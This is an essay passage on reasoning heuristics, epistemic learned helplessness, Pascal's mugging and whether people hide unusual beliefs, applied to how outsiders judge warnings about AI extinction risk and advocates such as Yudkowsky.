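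### Rules that are nearly always right

Scott Alexander has written a series of fables about "heuristics that almost always work". In one, a security guard at a pillow shop learns that every noise he hears is the wind. If he stops getting up to look, he will still be right 99.9% of the time, but the shop could replace him with a rock that has "there are no robbers" written on it. In another, a sceptic researches a hundred strange claims and finds them all false. She then skips the research and insults anyone who says something weird, and although she goes on being right, a rock could replace her too.

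Alexander mainly worries that people will mistake the rock for an expert. Someone who is 99.9% certain that a claim is false asks several sceptics, who all reject it, and becomes 99.999% certain. But if the sceptics reject every strange claim, their agreement is no better evidence than that of Goldman's disciple, who always sides with his guru. A columnist who would dismiss anything that sounds like science fiction therefore tells the viewer nothing new about AI risk.

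Judging people by their track records can make this worse. Alexander imagines an island with a volcano that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Some of the queen's advisers study the lava and occasionally say it looks strange. Others always say it won't erupt. The second group has the better record, so she promotes them, and after five hundred years nobody at court still studies the lava. The chance of at least one eruption in that time is about 39%.

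The fables slightly understate the case for relying on the rock. The guard can investigate a noise by walking across the shop, but evacuating an island is expensive, and if the queen ordered it whenever the lava looked strange, her subjects would soon refuse to leave. Alexander himself says that people who are often tempted by ridiculous-sounding ideas should cherish the rock. He objects to experts who consult it secretly when their job is to find the exceptions.

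*Formalizing the "AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous" argument*, a LessWrong post, makes a serious case for using such rules on AI risk. It argues, among other things, that people mostly hear about an idea because it is good or exciting. Imagine 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are good and 100 are exciting, with no connection between the two. Ten will be both, 90 will be good but dull, and 90 will be exciting but bad. People will hear about these 190 ideas and not the other 810. All the dull ideas they hear about will be good, but only a tenth of the exciting ones will be.

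So it makes sense to be more suspicious of an idea that could have come from a film. An exciting idea can reach you without being good, so you can't assume that somebody has tested it. But one in ten of the original thousand ideas were good too, so an exciting idea is no worse than one picked at random.

The post's writer found the technical arguments for AI risk at least as strong as these rules of thumb. The writer would have put the risk at around 99% based on Yudkowsky's picture of AI progress, but lowered this to about 60% because good theories often fail in unexpected ways. Several readers replied that such rules count for much less once you have looked at the argument, much as Graves had replied to Cegłowski. The writer answered that Marx's arguments for the collapse of capitalism probably seemed strong too.

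### When checking makes things worse

Unlike the foundation's reviewer, ordinary people don't always get the right answer when they check a claim, and Alexander wrote *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* about what they should do instead. After his experience with crackpot histories, he decided to accept what professors of archaeology say. If someone shows him a brilliant argument that the mainstream account of the Bronze Age is wrong, he will agree that it makes sense and refuse to change his mind. He reasons that when false arguments sound as convincing to him as true ones, being convinced is no evidence that an argument is right.

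Suppose a reader finds 90% of true claims convincing when she looks into them, and 30% of false ones. If she investigates all 1,000 claims, she will end up believing 9 truths and 297 falsehoods. If she first ignores people with odd beliefs, as the reviewer did, she will believe about 4 truths and 15 falsehoods. The rule costs her 5 truths and spares her 282 mistakes. (She would do better still to remember how easily she is fooled, and believe none of them.)

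Some of those mistakes could do great harm. Alexander mentions research suggesting that terrorists are disproportionately well educated, and that many are engineers. He speculates that clever engineers may never have met an argument they couldn't judge, and so may never have learned to distrust one. Doctors go to the other extreme. They usually protect patients by waiting for more evidence, because many exciting new studies turn out to be wrong, though people complain that doctors ignore them.

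In the comments, a law student described a case in which good arguments misled a whole profession. In 1927 the US Supreme Court voted eight to one to uphold a law allowing compulsory sterilisation. The student had read the legal and scientific arguments of the period and found them very convincing. The only dissenter was Pierce Butler, an unpopular conservative whom the student considered wrong about everything else, though another reader mentioned a second lone dissent of his that later judges agreed with. Butler gave no reasons, so he may have been lucky. But the most admired judges in the country accepted these arguments and made a cruel decision, and someone who judged Butler by his reputation would have ignored the only justice who got it right.

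Alexander restricts his own helplessness to notoriously misleading arguments in fields he knows little about, and he is glad that some people never learn it. He says these people are more likely to become homeopaths or terrorists, but that only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong. This is a good reason for the viewer to distrust her own reaction to a clever book about AI, but not for machine-learning researchers to leave the book unread.

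### Pascal's mugging

The reviewer's break-even point depends on how much a true claim is worth, so a warning that everyone may die seems worth checking no matter who gives it. If the US government spent $100 million investigating AI risk, it would cost each American about 30 cents. One objection is that any crank can claim that everyone will die, and can raise the stakes at will by adding, for example, a trillion people in another dimension.

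Yudkowsky named this problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger asks you for five dollars and says that if you refuse, he will use magic powers from outside our simulated world to kill a number of people far too large to write out. You think he almost certainly can't do this, but the number is so large that multiplying it by your tiny probability still gives an enormous expected number of deaths.

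Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, turned it into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which holds ten livres, enough to buy one happy day. In return he offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life, by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the man can and will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion. His expected gain is

1,000 quadrillion × 1 / 10 quadrillion = 100 happy days

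for the price of one. Pascal can't find a mistake in the sum, so he hands over the wallet.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom recommended paying the mugger. Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his own grasp of rationality than pay. But if multiplying probabilities by stakes leads to paying, people need another way to decide which people with odd beliefs to listen to, and there are several proposals.

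One reply to the mugger is that bigger promises should be harder to believe. Bostrom's Pascal reasons this way at first. He gives the mugger one chance in 1,000 of bringing back ten times the money, but a far smaller chance of bringing back 2,000 times as much. If the probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows, the mugger gains nothing by promising more. Robin Hanson suggested something similar in a comment on Yudkowsky's post, cited in Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*. He thought we could assume that a random person's claims about their powers have very little connection with whether huge numbers of people will be hurt.

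Another option is to cap how much any outcome can be worth. If *n* people live good lives, for example, the value might be 1 − 1/n², which approaches 1 but never reaches it. Even a huge promised benefit then can't make up for a tiny enough probability. A LessWrong commenter showed that under this formula, ten people living good lives for certain have a value of 0.99, while a 90% chance of a practically unlimited number has a value of only about 0.9. Someone who followed the formula would let nearly everyone die to avoid a 10% chance that nobody survived. A gentler formula would have less extreme results, but any cap has some effect of this kind.

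A more practical reply is that you could do something better with the money. Even if vast rewards are possible, a mugger who has just failed to rob you is unlikely to provide them. Another LessWrong reader imagined that you pay the first mugger and have no money left when a second one turns up and proves his powers by making glowing letters appear in the air. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued along similar lines that a huge estimate based on little evidence should raise your expectations only slightly above those you would have for an ordinary charity. He was willing to support work on extinction risks if there was a strong case that the work would help, and not just that the stakes were large.

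None of these replies is completely satisfactory, because philosophers have shown that any rule that refuses the mugger also leads to another conclusion that is hard to accept. But a government doesn't need to solve the problem before deciding how to treat a warning. It can set aside a fixed sum for investigating strange dangers and spend it first on those with the best evidence. A crank who claims another trillion victims then gets no extra money, because he has added no evidence.

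Ozy Brennan pointed out that few people who worry about AI are acting on a one-in-a-billion chance, and Yudkowsky has said that people worried about extinction shouldn't argue from such tiny probabilities. A critic who thinks the chance really is one in a billion will see the warning as a Pascal's mugging, but she needs a basis for that figure other than an advocate's cryonics contract. At most, the contract is a reason to disregard the advocate's opinion, which leaves her with the estimate she had before hearing it.

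### Keeping quiet

So far the odd beliefs have been public, but if listeners punish people for them, people will learn to hide them.

In the earlier example of the viewer and her thousand speakers, 40 of the 800 careful speakers and 80 of the 200 credulous ones have cryonics contracts. What she can learn from a contract depends on which speakers still admit to having one.

| Who hides a contract | Chance a speaker is credulous if she knows of a contract | Chance if she knows of none |
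|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 67% | 14% |
| 90% of both groups | 67% | 19% |
| 90% of careful customers, 50% of credulous ones | 91% | 17% |
| No careful customers, 75% of credulous ones | 33% | 19% |

In the second row, a known contract is as strong evidence as before, but she will hear of only 12 instead of 120. Not hearing of one now tells her almost nothing, since 20% of all speakers are credulous. The last two rows are worse for her because the meaning of a known contract has changed and she can't tell in which direction. Careful people may hide their contracts more often because they foresee the reaction, or less often because they are more honest. If they hide them less often, she will be punishing people mainly for being honest.

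Members of LessWrong argued about this in 2010. One of them wrote that Yudkowsky's outlandish claims, such as his remark that parents who don't sign their children up for cryonics are lousy parents, on average put people off thinking about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). The writer admitted taking longer to consider the risk seriously for this reason, partly to avoid being associated with such claims. The writer guessed that better public relations might raise the share of people unconventional enough to listen from 1% to 5%.

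Others disagreed. One reader had become interested because of Yudkowsky's essays, and thought any mathematics student could see that he was nothing like a UFO enthusiast. Another liked that he was willing to say whatever followed from his beliefs. Nobody had any data beyond their own and their friends' experience, and people the claims had driven away were unlikely to be on LessWrong to say so.

One supporter of cryonics had a different objection to the remark about parents. Calling someone a lousy parent implies that they treat their children badly in other ways, and not buying cryonics is very weak evidence of that. Advocates make the same objection when critics judge them on AI by their views about cryonics. Yudkowsky's inference was no better, because he too judged people's general quality by one unusual test.

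Many effective altruists remember Peter Hurford's advice in *You have a set amount of “weirdness points”. Spend them wisely* (2014). Hurford argued that someone who urges friends to give half their income to MIRI, become vegan, buy cryonics and support open borders will probably persuade them of nothing. Hurford suggested choosing the most important of these and being as normal as possible otherwise. The post also proposed that effective altruists might leave AI risk to MIRI and not talk about it much elsewhere. Hurford warned that the evidence for this advice wasn't strong.

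The psychologist Edwin Hollander had described a similar idea in 1958, under the name "idiosyncrasy credits". Members of a group earn credit by contributing to it and meeting its expectations, and the group then tolerates more unusual behaviour from them. On Hollander's account, a group would therefore tolerate more odd opinions from a researcher with a distinguished record than from a newcomer.

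Readers of Hurford's post also objected that an odd belief can make people who share it more willing to listen to you, and that anyone who keeps adjusting their opinions to please others may lose track of what is true. One reader, who had always felt like an outsider, said the idea had been harmful because being disliked now seemed to damage the whole movement too. By 2022 Hurford thought the movement was established enough to tolerate more oddity, and called for "keeping EA weird". Hurford said subjects such as AI risk would never have received attention without that weirdness.

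Yudkowsky and Soares appear to have followed something like the earlier advice. In *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, a review in Arc, Konstantinou says they "downplay their transhumanist commitments" in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* because they want a broad coalition to stop the most advanced AI research. They still think a safe superintelligence would be desirable one day, perhaps after people have re-engineered themselves to be smart enough to build it.

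Calling this deception would be too strong, because Yudkowsky has published his hopes for the future for decades and a book about extinction doesn't need a chapter on them. But a reader who knew only the book could easily mistake Yudkowsky and Soares for people who dislike advanced technology. This matters more to a political ally than to someone judging the argument. An ally who wants to ban superintelligence permanently should know that they hope to allow it eventually, even if their judgment about the danger is excellent.

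Within the community, people may instead have an incentive to profess odd beliefs. In the talk he published on Idle Words, Cegłowski claimed that more outlandish ideas about AI risk earn you more credibility with other enthusiasts, because they show you have the courage to follow an argument to the end. Hollander's account allows for this, since the credits depend on what a particular group expects. A computer scientist who expects to be revived after death might lose credit for saying so on television but gain it with friends at a party in Berkeley. He would have a reason to understate the belief to viewers and overstate it to his friends, so neither audience would learn what he really thinks.

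Cegłowski offered no evidence beyond his impression of the industry, and some of what members say suggests otherwise. The readers who complained about Yudkowsky in 2010 did so on the website he had founded. Alexander writes that he has never heard a coherent argument against Bostrom's simulation argument, but has also never met anyone who fully accepts it and lives accordingly. He calls this reluctance commendable, which would be surprising if the community gave credit only for following arguments to their conclusions.
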